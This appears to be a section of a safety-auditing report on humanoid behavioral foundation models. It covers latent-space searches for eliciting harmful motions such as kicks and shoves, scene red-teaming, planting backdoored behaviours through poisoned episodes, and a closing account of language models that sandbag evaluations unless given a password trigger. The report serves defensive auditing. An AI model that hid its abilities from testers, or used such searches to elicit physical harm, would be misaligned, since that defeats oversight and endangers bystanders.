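### The cross-entropy method

Li and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find the vector that let a loaded G1 stand on one leg. Applied to a latent vector, it works like this:

1. Centre a bell-shaped distribution on the vector from the zero-shot prompt.
2. Draw a batch of vectors from it and run each one in the simulator.
3. Score the runs and keep the best few, called the elites.
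4. Move the centre towards the average of the elites, and adjust the spread to match theirs.
5. Repeat with the new distribution.

*Demo-JEPA* (2026), which uses the method to choose sequences of robot actions, gives the update for the centre M as

$$M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{elite}}$$

where β controls how much of the old centre remains. The method needs only a ranking of the runs, so it works with any score and without access to the network's internals.

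Li and colleagues scored each vector by

$$J(z)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(r_{\text{task}}(s_t)-\alpha_R\sum_k r_k(o_t,s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The second part subtracts the penalties used in training, such as those for slipping feet and joints near their limits. For the one-legged stance, Li and colleagues added a task reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres up without touching anything. According to their project page, the search took less than two minutes in simulation, and the resulting vector worked on the physical robot. An attacker could drop the penalties, though movements that would incur them may fail on real hardware.

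Another search, over sequences of vectors, aimed to adapt a leap to a floor with different friction. It used 2,048 candidate sequences in each of six rounds and cut the tracking error by about 29%.

### LoLA and ReLA

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues introduced two other searches that leave the weights alone. Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA) compares vectors from the same starting state. It keeps a normal distribution over vectors, with its mean μ initially at the zero-shot vector $z_r$, and repeats these steps:

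1. Choose a starting state, either an ordinary one or one that the robot has reached during the search.
2. Draw k vectors from the distribution. Reset the simulator to the chosen state before each one, and run it for n steps.
3. Add up the discounted rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of each run, plus $\hat V_i$, the model's own estimate of what would follow (the successor features predicted at the end of the run, multiplied by $z_r$):

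$$R_i=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^n\hat V_i$$

4. Compare each score with the average of the others, and move μ towards the vectors that did better:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Here η is the step size and σ is the spread of the distribution. The main text keeps σ fixed, while the appendix describes learning it along with μ, so anyone repeating the method should try both. Suppose five vectors score 10, 12, 8, 20 and 10, and each score is compared with the average of the other four. The fourth beats that average by 10, the second equals it, and the first, third and fifth fall short by 2.5, 5 and 2.5. The mean therefore moves towards the fourth vector and away from those three.

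Resetting the simulator starts all the compared runs from the same state, so none can win because of a lucky starting position. LoLA therefore requires a simulation of the robot, which can return to any state it has visited, whereas a physical robot can't return to the middle of a fall. Users can then transfer the result to a real robot, as Li and colleagues did. A vector that works only from a convenient reset state shouldn't count as a success, so the fresh runs should start from ordinary states.

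Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA) needs no resets. It learns a small correction to the model's predicted returns:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r+Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)$$

The first term is the frozen model's value for the reward that its features can express, and Q_res is a new network that accounts for the remainder (the reward error from the screening step). As the robot moves, ReLA stores each step with its true reward and trains Q_res so that the total approaches

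$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. In practice ReLA trains two copies of Q_res and uses the lower prediction, to limit overestimation. It then changes z in the direction that raises the predicted value of the policy's actions:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\hat Q(s,\pi_z(s))\big]$$

The search therefore adjusts a few hundred numbers at most, while the policy network has millions.

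LoLA's final term is probably best left out when auditing for harms. With γ = 0.98, the term is discounted to 13% of its value after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250, and removing it made little difference in the experiments. Without it, the auditor can score whole runs, including the order of events and the force on a simulated bystander.

A harm predicate makes a poor search score because it returns only 0 or 1. If all five runs return 0, there is no difference in score for LoLA to use, so μ doesn't change. The auditor should search with a graded score, such as the smallest distance between the foot and the bystander, and use the predicate only on the fresh runs.

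### How much the searches gain

Sikchi and colleagues tested their methods on four BFMs and 64 tasks. Three of the models, trained with FB, HILP and Proto Successor Measure, controlled four simple bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard simulated benchmark, on 19 tasks. The fourth, Meta Motivo, was tested on its 45 humanoid rewards. Each search ran for 300 episodes with five random seeds, and each score was an average over 50 episodes.

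Within 20 episodes, LoLA scored about 10% higher than the zero-shot policy on the simple bodies and 40% higher on the humanoid. Twenty humanoid episodes are only 200 seconds of simulated movement, enough for at most six updates with Sikchi and colleagues' settings. Over the full searches, latent adaptation gained 10–30% on the simple bodies and 40–50% on the humanoid.

LoLA was the only method that improved steadily on every model. ReLA improved steadily on the humanoid but got worse at first on the simple bodies, mostly in a task where a point moves through a maze. LoLA was also far faster, running about 2,200 simulated steps a second compared with 14 for ReLA.

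For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole policy network with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic, a network that predicts returns. Performance fell at first on all four models, by much more than with ReLA. On Meta Motivo, the controller lost its abilities within a few steps of fine-tuning and did not quickly recover them.

The 20-episode figure doesn't include tuning the search. Sikchi and colleagues tried up to 18 combinations of rollout length, reset probability and step size for LoLA, and kept the settings that did best across tasks for each model. An attacker could use those settings without repeating the tuning, but a new robot might need different ones.

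Another group got smaller gains. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues ran both methods on an FB model with 16 tasks for the same kind of simple body:

| Method | Average score, 16 movement tasks | Average success, 8 maze and manipulation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FB, zero-shot | 592.5 | 45% |
| LoLA | 616.9 | 42% |
| ReLA | 585.8 | 39% |
| ZOL, their own method | 627.2 | 47% |

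LoLA gained only 4% on the movement tasks, and ReLA lost 1%. The researchers who reported these results may have tuned rival methods less carefully than their own. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. LoLA raised a simulated cheetah's walking score from 544 to 801 but lowered a walker's from 922 to 884. An auditor who cares about one behaviour, such as a kick, therefore can't rely on an average gain and should try more than one search. Rewards are rare in the mazes and manipulation tasks, which may explain why LoLA didn't help there. Rewards would also be rare in a search for many kinds of harm.

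ZOL itself needs no new episodes. It starts from the zero-shot vector and uses the visit ratio w that F and B predict for each stored state (a policy's time there relative to the state's share of the data). The search raises

$$J(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[w_z(s)\,(r(s)-\bar r)\big]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(w_z(s)-1)^2\big]-\lambda_2\,\|z-z_r\|^2$$

The first term is the predicted return, measured against the average reward $\bar r$. The other two discourage policies far from the data and vectors far from the prompt. Fewer search steps generally worked better, and the researchers suspect that longer searches over-optimise the objective. ZOL can improve a prompt with little compute before the simulator runs start, but it won't find a harm that depends on states missing from the data.

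These experiments are good evidence that a single prompt understates what a frozen controller can do, so an audit that stops at the first prompt will miss behaviours. But they all used ordinary tasks, such as walking, jumping and raising the arms, so they don't measure how well the controller can hurt someone. When the features express a harm badly, a search has more room to improve on the prompt, but the family may also contain no good policy for that harm. A higher return also doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of injury. A 40% gain on a kicking reward could mean that the robot kicks more often, or that it kicks no more often but gets into position sooner.

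### Why the first prompt falls short

A prompt could perform poorly because the family contains nothing better or because the model picks the wrong member. To find out which, Sikchi and colleagues used a slower search, TD3-z. It starts from a random vector z, trains a new critic, and adjusts z for three million steps while the pretrained policy network stays frozen. They ran it with the true reward and with the substitute reward that the model builds from its features, using both the recorded training data and new experience for each. They left out Meta Motivo, because it has no fixed dataset, and also the point mass.

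With the substitute reward and the recorded data, the search already beat the prompt by about 10–15% for HILP and Proto Successor Measure. The gap arose because pretraining has to improve every policy in the family at once, and it hadn't made each one the best for its own reward. The model's translation of the reward can't explain the gap, because the search used the same translation.

The true reward gave consistently better results, so translating it into the substitute reward also loses information. Searching on new experience with the substitute reward sometimes worsened results. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the features predict rewards badly in states unlike the training data, which leads the search towards behaviours whose rewards are mispredicted. An auditor should therefore score each run with the harm itself, never with the model's reconstruction of it.

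On these bodies, ReLA found better policies in 200 episodes, or 200,000 steps, than TD3-z did in three million steps. The prompt and the model's own predictions therefore save a lot of work, even though neither is accurate. When the researchers started LoLA or ReLA from an uninformed vector instead, the scores began lower and took much longer to catch up, if they did at all. It therefore makes sense to search from the best prompt before trying random starts, and to give the random starts more episodes.

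### Searching without labelled states

A person may not have the stored states that a reward prompt needs, or may be unable to write the reward as a formula. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, showed that a few episodes of feedback can replace both. Their method, OpTI-BFM, records the features φ and the reward r at each step and fits a running estimate of the task:

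$$\hat z_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{i\le t}\phi(s_i)\,r_i,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i\le t}\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}$$

V records which features the robot has already met. The next vector is the one that maximises

$$\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}\hat z_{t-1}+\beta_t\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}V_{t-1}^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}$$

The first term is the return that the current estimate predicts, and the second is a bonus for policies that lead to unfamiliar features. In practice, the method compares 128 candidate vectors at each step and uses the best.

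On 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, OpTI-BFM matched the usual prompt within five episodes, using 5,000 rewards compared with the prompt's 50,000 labelled states. LoLA progressed more slowly in the same test, where it had no resets and no informed starting vector. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) arrived at nearly the same rule in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* but tested it only on a grid of 81 squares.

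OpTI-BFM assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it mostly recovers the vector a well-labelled prompt would have given. An auditor could run it first, then use LoLA to improve on the result.

The methods also demand different access, which affects who could use them:

| Search | What the person needs from the model | New episodes | Resets to chosen states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Permission to send vectors | Yes | A similar start for each run |
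| LoLA without its final term | Permission to send vectors | Yes | Yes |
| ReLA | The networks, including their gradients | Yes | No |
| ZOL | F, B, the policy and labelled stored states | No | No |
| OpTI-BFM | The feature and successor-feature networks | Yes | No |

### When the weights can change

Fine-tuning may still be a threat even though Meta Motivo collapsed under TD3. Sikchi and colleagues used a plain method, and they note that a penalty for straying from the original policy might prevent the collapse. *Ada-BFM* (2026), a method for adapting humanoid BFMs to terrain and objects, learned faster than training from scratch and kept much of the original range of motion. An auditor should therefore try more than one fine-tuning method and shouldn't stop at the initial drop.

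Adaptation is also improving quickly. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) studies how to elicit contact-rich behaviours outside the training distribution from pretrained humanoid controllers, which is close to what an auditor of physical harm needs. Related searches work on other kinds of robot model. *Rho* (2026) adapted a model that follows written instructions to six difficult manipulation tasks by adjusting its behaviour in latent space. With 50 supervised episodes per task, average success rose from 57.5% to 73.3%. An auditor who reports "not found" should therefore include the date as well as the list of procedures.

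### Plotting success against cost

One successful search gives one cost, which may have been lucky. To draw a curve, the auditor repeats the whole search m times, with new random seeds. At each cost c, take the best vector that search j has found so far and measure $q_j(c)$, the share of fresh runs in which it produces the harm. The height of the curve is the average:

$$\hat p(c)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}q_j(c)$$

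The elicitation cost is the point where the curve first reaches τ. The fresh runs are part of the measurement, so they don't count towards c. Labels, episodes and GPU-hours need separate plots, since OpTI-BFM, for example, uses more episodes to reduce the number of labels it needs. A logarithmic cost axis helps because the costs of interest can range from one episode to a hundred thousand.

The same plot should show a controller trained from scratch for the same harm. Here is an invented example for a kick:

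| Episodes | Latent search | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 55% | 0% |
| 100 | 80% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 95% |

At τ = 0.8, latent search needs 100 episodes and training from scratch needs between 10,000 and 100,000, so the pretrained model reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The frozen controller never reaches τ = 0.9, so any report of the saving should state the value of τ.

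Measured learning curves can also cross. In *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026), a pretrained model did better than one trained from scratch when both had little data from the robot. On some datasets, the model trained from scratch overtook it after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 samples. The savings from pretraining can also be modest. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), pretraining on simulated kitchen tasks cut the number of demonstrations needed for new tasks by a factor of about three. Both papers studied models trained on recorded examples, so their figures are weak evidence about BFMs.

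TD3-z can't serve as the from-scratch curve, although Sikchi and colleagues describe it as training from scratch. Only its critic and vector start from random values. The policy network, which turns the vector into movement, is pretrained. Someone without the BFM would have to train that network too, which for a humanoid includes training it to stand.

A better baseline is the set of specialists that Tirinzoni and colleagues trained from scratch with TD3, one for each of the 45 humanoid rewards that Sikchi and colleagues later used:

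| Method | Average return | What each task required |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Motivo, zero-shot | 152 | About 12 seconds, including the run |
| Meta Motivo with LoLA | Roughly 210 | 20 episodes |
| Planning with an exact simulator | 179 | At least 30 minutes of computing per episode |
| TD3 from scratch | 250 | 100,000 episodes |

The LoLA figure is approximate because it adds 40% to the zero-shot return. The table also doesn't show that Meta Motivo needs 5,000 times fewer episodes to produce these behaviours, because TD3 ended at a higher score and may have passed 210 long before its last episode. Tirinzoni and colleagues report only TD3's final score, so we can't tell when it reached 210. They also took the best of five training runs for each reward, so a fair count would include the episodes from all five.

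For a harmful behaviour, the auditor would have to rerun this baseline using the same graded score as the latent search. The plot should also include planning, which needs no pretrained model and beat the zero-shot prompt on these 45 rewards.

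## Testing sequences, surroundings and language commands

The tests so far mostly cover a single run with a single vector, z. In ordinary use, a person or a planning program may change z every few seconds, in a room with people and furniture. An audit that clears every behaviour on its list can therefore still miss harm that occurs only when the controller performs several of them in a particular order, or one of them in a particular place.

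Suppose a humanoid robot can lift a box, walk, lean forward and let go. An auditor who tested each action separately would find nothing to worry about. But if the robot lifts the box, walks up to a seated person, leans over them and lets go, the box lands on the person.

### Counting sequences and cutting the search

Adding standing and turning makes six skills. If the robot can switch every two seconds, a ten-second run has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences, and a thirty-second run has 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion. Testing all of the thirty-second sequences at a million runs a day would take almost 1,300 years.

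To keep the search manageable, the auditor splits the harm into three milestones: the robot holds the box, the box is above the person, and the hands open. If each milestone takes at most ten seconds, the auditor tries 7,776 sequences for the first, saves the simulator's state when one succeeds, and starts the next search from that state. The three searches need 23,328 short runs in total.

This can fail if the saved state is a bad starting point, such as when the robot holds the box but is about to topple. Keeping ten different ways of reaching each milestone raises the total to about 163,000 runs, which is still feasible. The auditor should then replay the whole sequence from an ordinary start. Milestones don't help with a harm nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to run some random sequences too.

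A harm predicate for a sequence has to include the order of events. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, a study of unsafe behaviour in robot arms, use a pair of tests for this. A run counts as harmful if

$$\phi_{\text{pre}}(t_1)=1\ \text{ and }\ \phi_{\text{cons}}(t_2)=1\quad\text{for some } t_1<t_2$$

Here φ_pre could be "the box is above the person" and φ_cons "the hands open". Taken literally, this sequence also flags a robot that passes the box over someone, sets it down on a table and lets go. To exclude that case, the auditor should require that the box is still above the person when the hands open.

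### Predicting what happens after a switch

An auditor can narrow the search further by predicting where a sequence leads before running it. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this with quantities that an FB model already estimates. Suppose the robot starts in state s, follows policy 1 until it reaches a subgoal w, and then switches to policy 2. Write M₁(s, x) and M₂(s, x) for the discounted visits to state x when the robot starts in s and follows only policy 1 or only policy 2. By their theorem, the visits with the switch are

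$$M_{1\to 2}(s,x)=M_1(s,x)+\delta\,\big[M_2(w,x)-M_1(w,x)\big],\qquad \delta=\frac{M_1(s,w)}{M_1(w,w)}$$

The first term counts the visits to x if the robot never switched. The bracket subtracts the visits that policy 1 would have made after reaching w and adds those that policy 2 makes instead. The factor δ discounts this change for the H steps it takes to reach w. It equals the average of γ^H because the robot makes no visits to w before step H and afterwards behaves as if it had started there.

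For example, let w be a spot beside a workbench, 50 steps from the robot, and let x be "arm moving fast beside the bench". The first policy walks to the bench and waits there. The second swings the arm on the spot, which makes 10 discounted visits to x if the robot starts at the bench. Neither policy visits x when tested alone from the robot's current position. With γ = 0.98, δ is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so running the first policy and then the second makes about 3.6 discounted visits to x.

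In an FB model, the vector for reaching w is B(w), so

$$\delta\approx\frac{B(w)^{\top}F\big(s,B(w)\big)}{B(w)^{\top}F\big(w,B(w)\big)}$$

where F is averaged over the policy's actions. With 100 subgoals and 100 final policies, an auditor could score all 10,000 two-part sequences by arithmetic and simulate only the most worrying. The scores are approximate. Stojanovic and Proutiere found the visits before the switch hard to estimate, and in their experiments they left out one of the subtracted terms.

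They also used the theorem to train a planner, a second network that keeps choosing the next subgoal for the controller. One can add such a planner to a pretrained BFM without changing the controller's weights. They tested planners on a simulated ant that has to reach goals in mazes:

| Maze | FB | FB with planner | Their FB variant | Their variant with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47% | 50% | 70% | 87% |
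| Large | 21% | 20% | 37% | 66% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Teleport | 25% | 13% | 29% | 40% |

The planner helped their own variant a lot and plain FB hardly at all. To find out why, they combined FB's planner with the other model's controller. In the large maze, this combination succeeded nearly twice as often as FB's planner with FB's own controller. FB's subgoals were therefore useful, but its controller was bad at reaching them. An auditor who finds that a planner adds nothing to a BFM should test again whenever the developer improves the controller.

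In terms of the training and data required, a planner is one more procedure for obtaining a behaviour. They trained theirs for 500,000 steps on stored data, with no new episodes. They leave planning over chains of subgoals to future work and warn that errors could accumulate along a chain.

### Requests in words and videos

Writing a reward or recording a demonstration in the robot's own format takes some skill. Jajoo and colleagues point out that language and video can be more intuitive ways to prompt a BFM. Language and video prompts also let far more people ask for a behaviour, including people who don't know what a reward function is.

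Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, built such an interface for BFMs without labelling any of the robot's behaviour with words. It works in three steps:

1. Imagine: a video model turns the sentence into a short clip of the robot's body doing the task.
2. Project: an image-matching network finds the stored picture of the robot that looks most like each frame, and looks up the robot's state in that picture.
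3. Imitate: the BFM averages the features of those states to get z, as it would for any demonstration.

RLZero was tested on 25 written requests across four simulated bodies, five times each. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, compared the results with those of controllers trained separately for each request, and picked RLZero's in 83.2% of cases. RLZero needed about 25 seconds per request, while the closest rival method needed three to five hours of training. For the request "punch", given to a two-dimensional stick figure, GPT-4o picked RLZero's version four times out of five, but beating a weak rival doesn't show that the punch was good.

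A user can also skip the first step and supply a video. The researchers used 17 clips, some from YouTube and some made by AI. For a three-dimensional humanoid, they used an existing BFM, which imitated a karate kick position better than the rival method in all five trials. They did this without access to the BFM's training data, so an outsider with a downloaded model and a video clip could do the same.

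Requests can go wrong at each step. The first step used a small video model, which failed to generate a kick for a two-legged walker and a raised hand for the stick figure. In the second step, the matching network sometimes responded to the background instead of the body. It also confused the walker's head with its legs, because they look nearly the same. The third step averages the demonstration, which loses the order of events, so "step back, then let go" and "let go, then step back" can produce the same vector.

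A failed request for a kick is thus poor evidence that the controller can't kick. A better video model could make the same sentence work with no change to the BFM. The auditor should save the imagined clip, the matched states and the vector for each request, because these show which step failed. Testing many harmless sentences also makes sense, since a mistranslated one can lead to harm that nobody asked for and that a text-only filter would miss.

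Newer interfaces produce sequences. In *Plan, Don't Pose*, Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn a sentence into a series of vectors, one for each time step, which a frozen BFM carries out. Reproducing their main results takes about 50 hours on a single GPU, not counting the BFM. In one demonstration, the simulated body runs forward, turns left, punches, kicks to the right, and later waves happily.

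They measured how often the body performed the parts of a request in the right order:

| Parts in the request | Whole sentence at once | One clause at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39.5% | 67.1% |
| Four | 32.2% | 50.9% |

Guessing would score about 4% on three-part requests and 0.4% on four-part ones. The comparison somewhat favours the clause-by-clause version, because the scoring used its true boundaries and cut the other runs into equal lengths. But even that version got four-part requests wrong about half the time. If safety depends on the order, as with stepping back before letting go, such errors are a serious source of accidents.

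The clause-by-clause version also blends the vectors where two clauses meet, to make the movement smoother. Testing a walk and a punch separately doesn't test the blended vectors between them, so an auditor should also test the transitions.

Shvetsov and colleagues note that their network can't reliably produce behaviour outside the BFM's latent space, and that rare motions and motions that depend on objects remain difficult. A language interface therefore mostly makes the BFM's existing behaviours easier to call up.

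### A matrix of surroundings

Whether a motion causes harm depends on who is within reach and what is behind them. The floor and the load can also change the motion itself, as they did for the weighted G1 on one leg.

An auditor could begin with five factors and four settings of each:

| Factor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody nearby | Adult within reach | Adult against a wall | Seated person behind the robot |
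| Objects | None | Box in the robot's path | Glass at a table's edge | Knife on a table |
| Floor | Flat and dry | Slippery | Sloping | Steps |
| Load | None | 2 kg in one hand | 4 kg on the torso | Weight that shifts |
| Sensors | All working | Noisy | Readings drop out | Readings arrive late |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so testing 20 behaviours 20 times in each would take 409,600 runs. A standard statistical design called an orthogonal array reduces this to 6,400 runs. It uses 16 combinations, chosen so that every pair of settings, such as a slippery floor and a shifting weight, occurs together exactly once. But some harms occur only when three conditions are present at once, and the 16 combinations include only a quarter of the possible triples. Including all of them takes 64 combinations, or 25,600 runs.

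Auditors can also use fewer runs when a robot can't sense bystanders from a distance. BFM-Zero has no camera, so a bystander doesn't affect its movements until the robot touches them. An auditor can record one run and check it against thousands of possible positions for a person, up to the first contact. Only changes to the floor, load and sensor settings need separate runs, though measuring the force of any contact found requires new simulations. This doesn't work for a controller with depth sensing, such as P-BFM, because moving the person could change what the robot does.

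### Conditions the robot can't sense

A controller's sensors may not capture its whole situation. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, measured how much this matters for simulated bodies. In one test, they set the controller's reading of the state to zero in a randomly chosen fifth of time steps. In another, they trained the controller on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested it at twice the usual values without including the change in its inputs.

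They compared ordinary FB with a version that also receives the last four observations and actions, and with one that has a memory network covering the last 32 steps. These are average scores over four movement tasks for each body:

| Test | FB | FB with last four steps | FB with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, readings drop out | 117 | 345 | 673 |
| Four-legged robot, mass and damping doubled | 333 | 263 | 704 |
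| Cheetah, readings drop out | 182 | 109 | 173 |
| Cheetah, mass and damping doubled | 369 | 178 | 586 |

With complete readings and normal dynamics, FB scored 729 on the four-legged robot and 474 on the cheetah. The same kind of model can lose more than four fifths of its score when readings drop out. Adding memory almost solved the problem for the four-legged robot but didn't help the cheetah.

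These scores measure competence at tasks such as standing and running, so a low score can mean either more danger or less. A robot that loses its balance may fail to deliver a requested kick, but it may also fall when asked to walk past somebody. An auditor who tests only with perfect sensors could overestimate the risk of harm on request and underestimate the risk of accidents.

A controller with memory can respond differently to the same vector in the same state, depending on what happened just before. The auditor should therefore start runs after several different movements, not only from a simulator reset that also clears the memory.

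### Searching for dangerous scenes

A fixed matrix contains only the scenes that the auditor chose. Red teaming, a deliberate search for failures, can find worse scenes. Researchers have tried three relevant methods on robot arms, but apparently not on BFMs. They tested manipulation policies, which are trained to handle objects, and vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

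Zhang and colleagues searched for physical harm directly. They kept the instruction unchanged and added one hazardous object to the scene where harmless runs had shown the arm would pass or grasp. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved the object towards the arm's latest path and tried again, up to ten times. Across six VLA models in simulation, unsafe behaviour occurred in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes. Harms that need events in a certain order were harder to produce, averaging 66.1%, compared with more than 95% for instantaneous harms. On real arms, the rate was above 80%, although with only ten trials per task.

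OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary trials and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the hazardous ones. An improved version succeeded in 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. One likely reason for the increase in unsafe behaviour is that a robot has to reach a hazard before it can hit it, so improving a BFM might also make it behave unsafely more often. The researchers chose the scenes to cause harm, so these percentages aren't accident rates, but they show that a model can do its task well and still behave unsafely.

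The placement method should work well for BFMs, since it needs only recorded paths and a simulator, but the percentages don't carry over. In some scenes, the VLA models reached for the hazardous object instead of the one they were supposed to handle. A controller without a camera can't make that mistake, but it can't steer around the object either.

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that make a frozen policy fail. Their search bends an object slightly, runs the policy in a simulator, keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and varies them again. For 22 household objects, this reduced grasping success by an average of 76.3% relative to the original shapes. Random changes to the same parts of the objects reduced it by 65.1%, so much of the effect came from the policy's general fragility rather than the search.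 When the researchers printed two altered plugs and tested them on a real arm, insertion success fell from 90% to 22.5% for one shape and 55% for the other.

For a BFM that handles boxes, an auditor could use the same loop to vary a box's shape, weight or grip. Goel and colleagues counted failed tasks, but the auditor would need a score that separates harmless failures, such as being unable to pick up a box, from dangerous ones, such as dropping it from head height.

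The third method predicts failures without running the robot in the new conditions. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to alter pictures from normal trials, for example by adding blue lighting or a nearby person. They then measured how far each edited picture moved the policy's internal activity from its activity on training pictures. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited pictures for which this distance exceeds a threshold. They checked the predictions for two grasping policies and twelve kinds of change in more than 500 trials on a real robot. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

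Some results were hard to predict. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The second result is a good sign for competence but is very little evidence of safety, because a policy that ignores people would score the same with or without a person there.

An auditor can't use image editing on a BFM without a camera, but could still compare the controller's internal activity under new loads or floors with its activity in training, and simulate the most unusual cases first. Majumdar and colleagues warn that their method misses changes that don't show up in the pictures, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Similarly, a controller that senses only its own body can't detect anything it hasn't touched yet, so comparing its activity before contact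 can't identify a dangerous object in its path.

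## Checking that the audit finds behaviours known to be present

If an audit finds nothing harmful, the controller may be safe or the auditor's methods may be too weak. One way to tell is to run the same audit on controllers with deliberately planted harmful behaviours. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a BFM, but researchers have run such tests on language models and simpler versions on ordinary reinforcement-learning policies.

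### How a blind test works

A training team makes a set of controllers in simulation. It plants known harmful behaviours in some and leaves the others clean. An audit team receives the whole set without labels and audits each controller with its usual methods and a fixed budget. A referee keeps the answers and compares them with the audit team's reports. The comparison gives three figures:

- The detection rate is the share of planted behaviours that the audit team finds.
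- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean controllers in which the team reports a harm that isn't there.
- The cost to detection is what the team spends, in labels, episodes, GPU-hours and working hours, before it correctly reports a planted behaviour.

The detection rate means little by itself, because a team that flags every controller detects everything. The number of episodes needed to find a behaviour is hard to average, because there is no such number for behaviours the team never finds. It's better to report how many behaviours the team had found after a given number of episodes, for instance 12 of 20 after 100 episodes and 18 after 10,000.

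The training team could plant a behaviour in a BFM by adding recordings of a kick to the motion data, or by rewarding the robot during training for shoving while it carries something. The team could also use HaSD, a skill-discovery method described in the next section, and reverse its weight on human preferences. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a way to plant behaviours in conventional humanoid policies in simulation. The method mixes 500 poisoned episodes with 2,000 ordinary ones, so that a particular movement, such as bending one limb, triggers abnormal behaviour.

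The training team has to confirm that the planted behaviour works before handing over the controller. In *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), an agent that played a boxing video game averaged a reward of 52 in normal games and −63 in games with the planted trigger, which left little doubt that the planted behaviour worked.

The controller's ordinary skills need checking too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small language models with planted decision rules and found that their scores for general conversation averaged 86% of the original model's. In a second set of models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original. A humanoid controller that lost much of its ability to walk when a behaviour was planted could mislead auditors in a similar way. For Meta Motivo, the training team could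 compare scores on the usual 45 rewards and 50 poses before and after planting.

### Finding 18 of 20

The planted behaviours should vary in how hard they are to find, or an audit that catches only obvious ones could still score well. Here is an invented result:

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Arm swings out at head height in 1 of 50 random runs | 4 | 4 |
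| Rare | Backward lunge in 1 of 10,000 random runs | 4 | 4 |
| Reached by an obvious prompt | Kick that one pose request produces | 4 | 4 |
| Reached only by search | Kick that no prompt produces but latent search does | 4 | 4 |
| Present only in certain states | Shove that occurs only with a load in the left hand | 4 | 2 |

The observed detection rate is 18/20, or 90%. To see how far the true rate p could be from that, we can compute an exact 95% interval. Its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more finds would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would:

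$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;p=0.683$$

$$\sum_{k=0}^{18}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;p=0.988$$

The audit might therefore miss nearly a third of behaviours like these. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 82% and 95%. For the state-dependent behaviours alone, finding two of four is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, although the auditor can use the misses to decide where to look for a weakness. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it could be as high as 17% even if the audit raises no false alarms on 20 clean controllers.

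These intervals assume independent results. If the training team plants four behaviours in one controller by the same method, the auditors will tend to find all of them or none, so it makes sense to spread them over separately trained controllers.

### What happened with language models

Auditors did badly in the most relevant experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that conceal what they can do during tests. The training team supplied five language models. Two imitated a weaker model on some or all tasks unless the prompt contained a password-like trigger, which let the team verify the hidden ability. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

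An audit team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining two concealing models and three benign ones by reading transcripts, trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, catching one concealing model but recommending the other for deployment and flagging all three benign ones. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer exposed the concealing model it had missed, but the team became less sure about the one it had caught. It therefore still detected one of the two concealing models, while its false alarms fell from three to two, bringing its total to two of five correct.

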